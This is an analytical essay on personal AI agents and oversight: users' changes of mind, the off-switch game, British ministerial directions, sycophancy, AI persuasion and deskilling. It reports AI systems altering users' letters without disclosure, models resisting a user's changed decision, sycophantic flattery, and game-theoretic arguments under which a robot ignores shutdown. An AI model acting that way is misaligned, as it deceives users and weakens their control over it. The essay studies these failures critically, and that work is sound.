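### When the old instruction wins

People also change their minds without wanting the agent to stop. *When History Overrides Intent* tested what happens when an assistant's understanding of a user conflicts with a new instruction. In the study, 360 US residents managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. After the lead investor pulled out $6,000, the participants decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter.

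For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that kept the investment on hold instead of cancelling it, and didn't mention the change. Forty-five sent it, seven managed to send a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. When the assistant wrote what people asked for, 53 of 60 sent the cancellation. People who received the altered letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

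Some of the 45 people who sent the altered letter may have read it and preferred it. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted to suspend the investment, while the other 11 had sent a letter that contradicted what they said they wanted. Of the 60 people with the obedient assistant, 26 also ended up wanting to suspend the investment. The assistant followed a script and the money was imaginary, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

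The study also had six real models each help a simulated founder think through taking a company public, over ten turns. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did this cleanly. Another 36 announced a pause or delay instead, and 45 withheld the email. In a separate test about rehiring a dismissed employee, some models resisted the user's change of mind after a long discussion. But when five of the models received the same instructions at the start of a new conversation, they carried out all 130 requests.

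An easy precaution would therefore be to give an important change of plan in a new conversation and then read the result as if a stranger had written it. This may not work with an agent whose memory carries over between conversations.

### The off-switch game

Yue's agent doesn't seem to have considered her order to stop and rejected it, but a more capable agent might do so if it concluded that she was making a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off.

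The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't certain what that is. It can act without asking her, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. Suppose an action has a 0.8 chance of being worth +10 to her and a 0.2 chance of being worth −20, while switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
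- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring is better by 4, the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. The robot has no reason to resist because it treats her pressing the switch as evidence that the action was bad for her.

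Now suppose she gets it wrong with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.2 × ε × 20, or 8 − 12ε. This falls below 4 once ε exceeds one third, and the robot then does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

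As agents improve, the same reasoning can count against deferring to adults. Suppose a better agent proposes only actions that have a 99% chance of being good. Acting at once is worth 9.7, and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε. The agent should now defer only if she errs less than about 2% of the time. Her judgment may be as good as before, but the agent has much less to gain from it.

The game also assumes that the person knows something the robot doesn't. In the version in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the person knows what the action is worth and the robot is unsure. This is reasonable for an email that she wants to keep, but it doesn't fit the pension saver well, because she knows less than her agent about Fund G's charges. She may still know something decisive that the agent doesn't, such as her plan to move abroad next year.

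Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in their model that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands when shown approval prompts, which is evidence against this assumption. In the example, deferring to someone who approves everything is worth 4, the same as not asking her.

### Who decides whether the person is competent?

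*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows that a robot can serve an imperfectly rational person better by working out what she really wants and acting on it than by following her literal orders. But this advantage shrinks or disappears if the robot misjudges how rational she is or doesn't know about something she cares about. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots might sensibly decide when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience.

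Ryan Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that this kind of reasoning makes the off switch depend on too many things going right. He shows that in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the broader theory behind the off-switch game, programming errors in the robot's model of human values can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. He prefers a robot that stops as long as one small, verified part of it works, even if its model of the person is wrong.

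I find this convincing for personal agents. The right to stop an agent matters most when its judgment has gone wrong, and its estimate of its user's competence is part of that judgment. An agent that has wrongly concluded its user is confused will treat her attempts to stop it as further signs of confusion. The provider also earns nothing from an agent that is switched off, so it has a reason not to look hard for this error.

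The law of England and Wales handles the question similarly for people. Someone who has signed a lasting power of attorney can revoke it while she has the capacity to do so, and the law presumes she has. If her attorney disagrees, the Court of Protection can decide, so the attorney doesn't have the final say on whether she is fit to dismiss him. An agent could likewise stop when told to and then alert a relative its user had chosen in advance.

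A stop command that always works would sometimes do harm. Someone with dementia might switch off the agent that reminds her to take her pills, or a thief might use a stolen phone to switch off the agent that watches the owner's bank account. Stopping halfway through a task can also be worse than finishing it. If an agent has cancelled someone's old home insurance but not yet bought the new policy, stopping leaves her uninsured. The agent should therefore give the user a list of unfinished tasks when it stops, but it shouldn't finish them first, because an exception for unfinished tasks could cover almost anything.

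These losses are smaller than in the game. The game's robot has to wait for the person before every action, so her mistakes can affect any of them. With a right to stop, the agent can act until she objects. If it takes 100 actions a year like the one in the first example, they are together worth 400 to her on average, and three mistaken stops that each block a good action lose her 30.

Competition gives people little reason to give up the right to stop their agents, because a stop button doesn't slow an agent down until someone presses it. But it does push them to weaken the arrangements that make the button effective. An agent that has lasting access to every account and shares its work among twenty other agents will get more done than one whose permissions lapse every night, and it will be much harder to stop.

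### After the agent stops

Yue could go back to sorting her own mail the same evening. Someone whose agent has run the household for five years has the same right to stop it, but she may not be able to manage without it. A dozen bills might be due that day, and she may have forgotten how to do some of the work herself. This dependence, like the trouble of moving to another agent, gives her a reason to keep one she no longer trusts.

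She can prepare for this while the agent still works well. She can keep her own copy of the passwords, contracts and payment dates somewhere the agent can't change them. She could also switch it off for a week each year, at a quiet time, and note which jobs she can't do without it.

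## Ministerial directions: how an adviser should disagree

Someone who depends on her agent will want to hear its objection, make up her mind, and have it do what she decided, rather than switch it off every time they disagree. Bagehot's ideal king had a right to warn his ministers but no duty to do so. The British civil service has a written procedure for officials to warn the ministers who give them orders.

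### A formal way to object

Every British government department has an accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, tells accounting officers in its rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, to test significant proposals against four standards.

- Regularity means that the spending has a legal basis and the necessary approval from Parliament and the Treasury.
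- Propriety means that it meets high standards of public conduct.
- Value for money means that it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- Feasibility means that the department can carry it out properly and on time.

If a proposal fails one of these standards, the official first tries to change it so that it passes. If that isn't possible and the minister still wants to go ahead, the official must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction, and specify which standard the proposal fails. The official must then follow the direction "without further ado". The official also sends the papers to the head of the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, and to the MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, and normally publishes the exchange. A direction can't make an unlawful action lawful.

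Officials aren't supposed to use this procedure to object to a minister's aims. The Treasury explains in *Protection of the UK's national security through public procurement* (2026) that ministers set the objectives and accounting officers consider whether the spending is an appropriate way to meet them. How much an objective matters is a political judgment. A personal agent could divide the roles in the same way. It should tell the pension saver that Fund G costs more than a similar fund. It can also tell her what it would cost to retire early and look after her father, but it shouldn't campaign against that plan.

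### The Rwanda letters

In April 2022 the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, wanted to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would take over responsibility for them and decide their claims. She hoped this would deter people from crossing the Channel illegally. Her department's accounting officer, Matthew Rycroft, assessed the plan in his *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel* (2022). He was satisfied that it was regular, proper and feasible. But it would be worth the money only if it deterred people, and he found the evidence for that "highly uncertain". He said the plan might still work, but he couldn't conclude that it would. He thought it entirely appropriate for her to decide to go ahead, and promised that the department would support the policy as well as it could.

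Patel replied the same day in *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft* (2022). She accepted that nobody could model the deterrent effect from the start. But the asylum system already cost more than £1.5 billion a year, and she expected costs to keep rising if the government did nothing. She thought it would be imprudent to let the lack of modelling delay the policy, and she formally directed Rycroft to proceed. The government published both letters three days later.

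Anyone who reads the letters can see what the two disagreed about. Neither claimed to have good evidence of deterrence, so they disagreed over whether to act without it, which is a reasonable thing for an elected politician to decide. Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, a think tank, made a similar point in PoliticsHome's *The relationship between ministers and the civil service can be bumpy*. He said Rycroft hadn't called the policy bad, but had said it lacked evidence of value for money.

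The procedure missed a legal problem with the scheme. Rycroft had been satisfied that it was regular, which includes having a legal basis, but in November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled it unlawful because Rwanda might return refugees to the countries they had fled. An adviser who objects to one feature of a plan may draw attention away from a worse one. In December, Rycroft (2023) told MPs that the direction also covered two later payments, £100 million made that April and £50 million expected the next year.

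Under the Treasury's rules, officials should go back to the minister when circumstances change significantly, and consider whether the plan needs a new direction. An agent should do the same. If its user lends a friend $2,000 over its objection and the friend doesn't repay it, the agent shouldn't treat the first loan as approval for a second.

### How often officials object

Ministers issued 104 directions between 1990 and April 2024, or about three a year. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* counts seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, most of them for emergency support to businesses. Durrant, in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, accepted that a crisis might explain the 2020 record but didn't want the government to get used to issuing so many. People may also pay less attention to warnings when they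 are frequent. This seems to have happened with Claude Code's testers, who refused a smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than early on. A personal agent would probably get its user's attention if it formally objected three times a year, but not if it did so three times a day.

An official may ask for a direction while agreeing with the plan. When the government stepped in to keep British Steel's blast furnaces running in April 2025, the accounting officer agreed with the decision but couldn't vouch for its value for money or feasibility, as Markson (2025) reports in *British Steel*. In his reply, *Maintaining operation of British Steel's blast furnaces* (2025), the minister noted that both men thought it was in the public interest. An agent could do the same when it has too little information, for example by telling its user that a house looks good but that the agent hasn't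 seen a survey.

Officials can also use a direction to hand over a decision they shouldn't make themselves. In February 2026 the Prime Minister asked Catherine Little, the accounting officer at the Cabinet Office, to approve a special severance payment for Sir Chris Wormald, the departing head of the civil service. Little replied, in her *Letter from Cat Little CB Civil Service Chief Operating Officer* (2026), that there was a potential conflict of interest because the head of the civil service has a role in managing senior officials like her, and she asked the Prime Minister to decide. Similarly, an agent whose maker earns a fee from one of two shops should disclose the fee and let the user choose the shop.

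Nobody knows how often officials should have asked for a direction and didn't. Prospect points out that many disagreements end in private discussion, which may mean that the official persuaded the minister or gave in. Asking for a direction can also harm an official's career. In 2016 the National Audit Office reported that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because of this risk. Some directions also stay secret. In March 2026 a Treasury minister declined to tell Parliament whether there had been any confidential ones since July 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026).

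### What AI companies ask of their models

Anthropic's 2026 constitution describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. It asks Claude to flag a course of action that seems mistaken while "respecting the principal's ultimate decision". OpenAI's Model Spec similarly asks its models to point out when a request seems to work against the user's own goals, and then leave the decision to the user. It adds that the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

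Both companies also let their models refuse, which an accounting officer who receives a lawful direction can't do without resigning. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a "conscientious objector" when it refuses. Claude has to be open about refusing and mustn't pass off deliberately weaker work as its best. The assistant that quietly turned people's cancellation letters into requests for a pause would have broken that rule. But Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for refusing, whereas an accounting officer has to name the standard at issue. Without a reason, a user can't tell whether the agent thinks her plan is illegal, harmful to someone else or merely against company policy.

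The models have a much lower threshold for objecting than officials do. Almost any purchase could be slightly better, so an agent that flagged every small flaw would be unbearable. A user could give her agent a short list of standards like the Treasury's. The agent might formally object only if a plan could lose her more than $500, would break a law, can't be undone, or contradicts something she has told it she wants. She needs no expertise to write such a list, so it would still work if the agent became far more capable than she is. The agent would have to judge when a plan meets one of these conditions, but accounting officers have to make similar judgments.

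The biggest gap is that nobody outside the conversation sees the exchange. Rycroft knew MPs and journalists would read his letter, which gave him a reason to be fair and Patel a reason to answer him properly. Most people wouldn't want strangers to read their agent's advice about money or marriage. An auditor could instead read a sample from users who agree, and check whether the agent objects less often when its maker earns a fee. Users can also keep the objections and review them after a year.

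### Agents that agree too readily

AI models, like officials who worry about their careers, can learn to avoid objecting. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, so if people prefer to be told they are right, the training rewards agreement.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, some of its own testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, raising their concern as an accounting officer should. OpenAI gave this little weight against favourable numbers and released the update because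 the users who tried it seemed to like it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how this kind of agreement affects people. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict than those who talked to a more balanced one, perhaps partly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. The effect appeared across a broad population, not only among vulnerable people.

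Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, for signs that people were handing over their judgment. They used a method designed to protect users' privacy. The patterns they found included Claude giving definitive moral verdicts on people who weren't present, and writing complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to disempower the user, though the rate was substantially higher for topics such as relationships. At that overall rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have up to 100,000 of these each day.

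The share of conversations with this potential for harm rose over time, which could reflect changes in the models, in who uses them or in what people are willing to discuss with them. Users also rated these conversations more highly. Sharma and colleagues measured potential rather than actual harm, so some of these users may have been happy with the outcome a year later. Still, a company that trained its agent on immediate ratings would be pushing it towards conversations like these.

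Competition makes this worse, because a company whose agent objects may lose users to one whose agent agrees. A user loses little by reading an objection, perhaps twenty seconds, so the pressure to drop honest disagreement falls mainly on companies. Companies could try asking people to rate advice a month later, when they know more about how it turned out. This might not favour honesty, since people who never repaired a friendship, for example, may still believe they were right.

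### Agents that argue too well

An agent that isn't sycophantic may have the opposite fault of winning every argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the first of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in an online text chat with a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and earned more if they changed more minds.

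The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and the debaters moved it by 8.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after eight hours of training with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They did slightly better, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

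The humans and the AI argued for the same proposals, so the AI's lead didn't come from having the better case. The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, as most people would want an honest adviser to do, so its lead didn't rely on emotional tricks either. The lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), and a wide capability gap would put most users in that group on most subjects.

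The results may not carry over exactly to personal agents. The participants were talking to a stranger about politics, and people may be more stubborn about their own savings. But an agent that has read its user's mail for years can choose the arguments that work on her. People also seem open to persuasion when money is involved. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

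### Making an objection easier to weigh

Much of the AI's lead came from how fast it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the trained debaters. That supports limiting how long an agent may argue, for example to one objection of fifty words. But over a conversation of about six exchanges, the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. A single short message would presumably have less effect, though the study didn't test one.

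Brevity makes the agent less persuasive when it is wrong, but also when it is right. Suppose an agent objects to 100 of its user's decisions. The table shows the number of mistakes it saves her from minus the number of good decisions it talks her out of. The percentages are illustrative.

| How the agent objects | She gives way when it is right | She gives way when it is wrong | Net gain if it is right 80 times | Net gain if it is right 60 times |
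|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues at length | 90% | 90% | 54 | 18 |
| Objects once, briefly | 40% | 40% | 24 | 8 |
| Objects and gives the best opposing case | 70% | 20% | 52 | 34 |

The brief objection does worst in both columns, but it lets her make more of her own decisions, which some people would value more than others. The opposing case makes her better at telling good objections from bad ones. With the more reliable agent, the opposing case leaves her slightly worse off than arguing at length would (52 against 54), and she would do best by always giving way, for a net gain of 60. With the less reliable agent, the opposing case is far better than either alternative, and she usually won't know which kind of agent she has.

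The 70% and 20% depend on the agent making a strong case against its own position. Rycroft did this fairly well in one sentence, when he wrote that the Rwanda plan might still deter people. But a very persuasive agent could present the other side accurately but unconvincingly, perhaps without intending to. A second agent from another company has less reason to do that, so she could have it argue for her original plan in front of the first agent. Both should have the same word limit, or the one that writes more may win.

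An agent's objection is easier to check when it says what would change the agent's mind. Suppose a user wants to put $12,000 into a friend's café. The agent could say it is about 70% sure she would lose most of the money, but that six months of accounts showing a profit would change its view. She can then ask her friend for the accounts instead of arguing about the restaurant trade. She can also check the agent's percentages by counting how often its predictions come true, as a LookOut user could, but mainly for the objections she overruled, because if she keeps her $12,000, she may never find out how the investment would have done.

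These methods can be combined. The one that requires the least effort from her is probably a short objection that includes the fact it depends on. If she wants more, she can ask for the opposing case or consult the second agent. Once she has decided, the agent should drop the subject unless something changes.

She may want an exception for fraud. If a caller claiming to be from her bank has spent two hours persuading her to move her savings, a fifty-word warning won't do much, particularly if the caller is an AI. The agent should always obey a stop command, but she can agree in advance to let it delay a payment. For example, she could tell it to hold any payment over $1,000 to a new recipient for a day if it suspects a scam. She can still send the money the next day, by which time she may have talked to someone other than the caller.

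## Agents that teach: school, workplace and chess experiments

People can weigh an objection more easily if they know a little about the subject, and an agent could teach the person it works for that much. Most experiments on teaching with AI come from schools, and they measure how well people do once the AI is gone, which is easy to overlook in daily life.

### A chatbot and a tutor in Turkish schools

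*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. After a maths lesson, the students solved practice problems with their notes and textbook, then sat an exam with no help. During practice, some could also use a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT, others could use a tutoring version, and the rest had no AI. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.

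| Students' AI during practice | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

The plain chatbot solved a problem if a student asked, and Bastani and colleagues concluded that students used it as a "crutch". The researchers wrote the tutoring version's instructions with help from teachers. According to KQED, the tutoring version gave hints without giving away the answer.

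The tutoring version prevented the harm. Its users more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than students who had practised alone. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Tech & Learning that he had expected the tutored students to do better. A person's results with an agent's help are therefore poor evidence of what she has learned, even if the agent was designed to teach.

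People may not notice the difference themselves. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who had used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their own learning. The pension saver could make good choices with her agent for ten years and wrongly conclude that she could make them alone.

### Later trials

Trials since then have disagreed about whether AI helps or harms learning on average. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to learning. Liu and colleagues ran trials with 1,222 people in total, and those who had used AI did 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards without it, which would put a typical AI user at about the 34th percentile of people who had worked unaided. Contractor and Reyes studied 211 people and found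 that those who had an assistant while learning scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without it, equivalent to about the 61st percentile. Most of that gain remained a week later.

The results look more alike when broken down by how people used the AI. Liu and colleagues found harm mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In the Contractor and Reyes trial, the gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. But people in these trials chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener students who would have learned more anyway. The Turkish experiment is better evidence because the researchers decided who got which version, and its results show a similar pattern.

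It is less clear that a more capable model teaches better. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools the results of many studies, found no significant difference between model versions, even though GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5. The paper suggests that the teaching tasks rarely needed the extra ability. Both models are now old, so this finding is weak evidence about current ones.

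Matching exercises to each student may help them learn. In a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools, every student had an AI tutor. For some students, chosen at random, an algorithm also adjusted the difficulty of the problems based on their performance and their conversations with the tutor. These students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than the others, according to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. The researchers equated this with six to nine months of extra schooling, but the tutor's inventor told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". A personal agent could also choose exercises to suit its user, since it would know which bills and contracts they keep asking about.

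### Fifty-two programmers and a new library

Adults at work have less time to learn than students do, and they usually have a deadline. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

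In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), programmers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Both researchers worked with Anthropic, which had no commercial reason to want this result.

The biggest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code fails. The typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors and had to work out what caused them, while the typical programmer with it ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the first group learned to debug by dealing with errors on their own. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

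They also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people worked | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from the AI, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
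| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had no AI | 26 | 23 min | 67% |

These groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. People also chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have asked better questions. Anthropic does not claim that the patterns caused the scores. The largest group, the seven who asked only about concepts, learned about as much as people with no AI and took about as long, so even careful use of the assistant did little for their learning or speed.

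The programmers who kept asking the AI to check their work were the slowest and learned the least. This result should worry anyone who plans to supervise an agent by asking it whether it is sure. People who retyped the AI's code scored about the same as people who pasted it.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment didn't measure what the programmers would have known a month later. The programmers also used a chat assistant, which left them to run the code and combine it themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from an agent that does the whole job.

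### Doctors without their AI

People can also lose a skill they already have. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI software to point out suspicious spots during colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel through a camera. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

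The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so something other than the AI may have changed. For example, if the doctors used the software on the patients who worried them most, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer growths to find.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

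| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. Their rate afterwards looks a little higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, because the doctors who found the most growths did a larger share of the later procedures. So the AI seems to have helped them without teaching them anything. Three of these doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so their figures are rough. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a small loss of skill, but hardly with one as large as the Polish estimate. The AI hadn't helped those doctors, so they may never have come to rely on it.

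It is uncertain from this evidence whether a few months of using AI makes an expert less skilled. The evidence that AI can keep a beginner from learning is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. The retired actuary who lets her agent switch funds therefore has less reason to worry than the pension saver, who has never chosen a fund herself.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

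The AI systems in these schools taught things that many people already know, but an agent far more capable than its principal might have to teach her something that nobody knows. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. They extracted its ideas in three steps.

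1. AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers before it chooses a move. The researchers assumed that a concept, such as a type of plan, corresponds to a particular direction in those numbers, which they write as a vector v. They searched for the v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ (the sum of the sizes of its entries) that still picked out the concept. This makes most of the entries zero, which strips out irrelevant information.
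2. They kept a concept only if it contained something missing from human games and if another AI system could learn it from examples.
3. They found positions that illustrated each concept well and turned them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, along with the move sequences it had calculated, before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzle counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

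| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, though one of them improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group tried the new puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so part of the gain may have come from warming up or from easier puzzles.

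In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where an enemy pawn could chase it away, then to the natural square. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defences around the enemy king and made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

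Other ideas were harder to learn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material for space but, after the lesson, missed its move in a new puzzle. Schut and colleagues noticed that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted more familiar strategies.

### Why chess makes teaching easier

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the right answer is much easier to establish there than in medicine or science. The rules never change, and a player can test an idea by playing it out. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo startled commentators with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Players still discuss the move, and they can return to that position as often as they like. The pension saver, however, can't go back to her thirties and choose a different fund.

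The pupils were also among the best chess players in the world, and the researchers relied on them to grasp a new idea from a handful of examples, without an explanation in words. AlphaZero was trained to win at chess, which was also its pupils' goal, and no company earned a fee from its choice of opening.

After the lessons, the grandmasters still missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves, so they could not have supervised it. The pension saver only needs to be able to make a tolerable choice without her agent and to notice when its choice looks odd, so she doesn't have to match its skill. The ideas she needs for this are old and simple. One is that small yearly charges add up to a large sum over a working life, which she can learn and check with a calculator however capable her agent becomes.

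The harder problem is deciding who chooses the lessons. If the company behind the agent earns fees from certain funds, the agent could teach a saver accurately about risk and inflation but never mention charges. It would be safer for the saver to get the list of topics from someone else, such as a pensions regulator, and have the agent explain each one.

### When the finished answer is one click away

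Several AI products already have features for learning, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory modes. In July 2026 Anthropic released a reflection feature that helps Claude users see what they used AI for and how it shaped what they did, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. These features help only people who use them, and experiments suggest many people will take a finished answer if it is easy to get.

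In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles in three phases, and some could ask an AI for help in the second. The researchers varied the cost of each request. The low-cost group asked for more help than the high-cost group. Between the first and last phases, the low-cost group improved by 1.32 points, the high-cost group by 1.66 and the group without AI by 1.95. The difference between the low-cost group and the group without AI could fairly easily be due to chance, but it fits the results from Turkey.

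Shen and Tamkin found out by accident how tempting an AI assistant can be. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings in a second pilot, about a quarter still did. They then recruited from a different platform and checked people's screens. People doing paid tasks online have a good reason to finish quickly, but people arranging car insurance after work do too.

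In the main experiment, 21 of the 25 AI users whose screens the researchers could watch asked for at least one explanation. However, they knew that they would be quizzed, while the woman who wants to rent a flat won't be quizzed on the terms of her lease.

The tutoring version in Turkey worked because it wouldn't give students the answer. Adults can get the answer from another chatbot in seconds, and most would resent an agent that withheld it. The agent could instead do the job first and teach afterwards. The two programmers who scored 86% worked in a similar way, getting their code first and then asking about it, though two people are very weak evidence. Teaching afterwards also doesn't delay the job. The agent could sign the lease at half past ten, before a rival gets the flat, and spend ten minutes that evening showing her which clauses it had checked and why. Doing this twice a week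 would take about 17 hours a year, and she would have to want to do it.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT's business school, argues in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?* that every action a person delegates strengthens some of her abilities and weakens others. He imagines a finance chief who goes through seventeen of an agent's recommendations after midnight and approves nearly all of them. She would have looked harder that morning, when she set the company's priorities, but the agent serves her in whatever state she is in at the keyboard.

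He proposes two remedies. One is a charter in which the user tells the agent what to do, what to question and when to ask. The other, which he calls Reflective Escrow, has the agent finish the work but hold it back until the user revises the request. The revision has to show that the user's understanding has changed, for example through a sharper criterion for success or a different trade-off. He would reserve Reflective Escrow for consequential matters.

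The MIT summary of the paper calls this approach theoretical, and Schrage reports no trial of it. Forcing a revision also seems wrong when the original request was fine, because people would learn to invent a change to get their work back. His sample charter handles this better by having the agent ask what has changed since the user's earlier decision and say so plainly if nothing has.

Schrage admits that agents that simply do things "may be more mercy than menace". The case for this is strong. People give up skills all the time and rarely miss them. Someone who lets software fill in her tax return and forgets the rules loses very little and saves a weekend. Keeping every skill would also be impractical. If an agent handled thirty kinds of household task and she needed two hours a year to stay competent at each, she would spend 60 hours a year practising, or a week and a half of full-time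 work. Shen and Tamkin don't defend every skill either, and expect programmers to have less need to remember the exact wording of commands.

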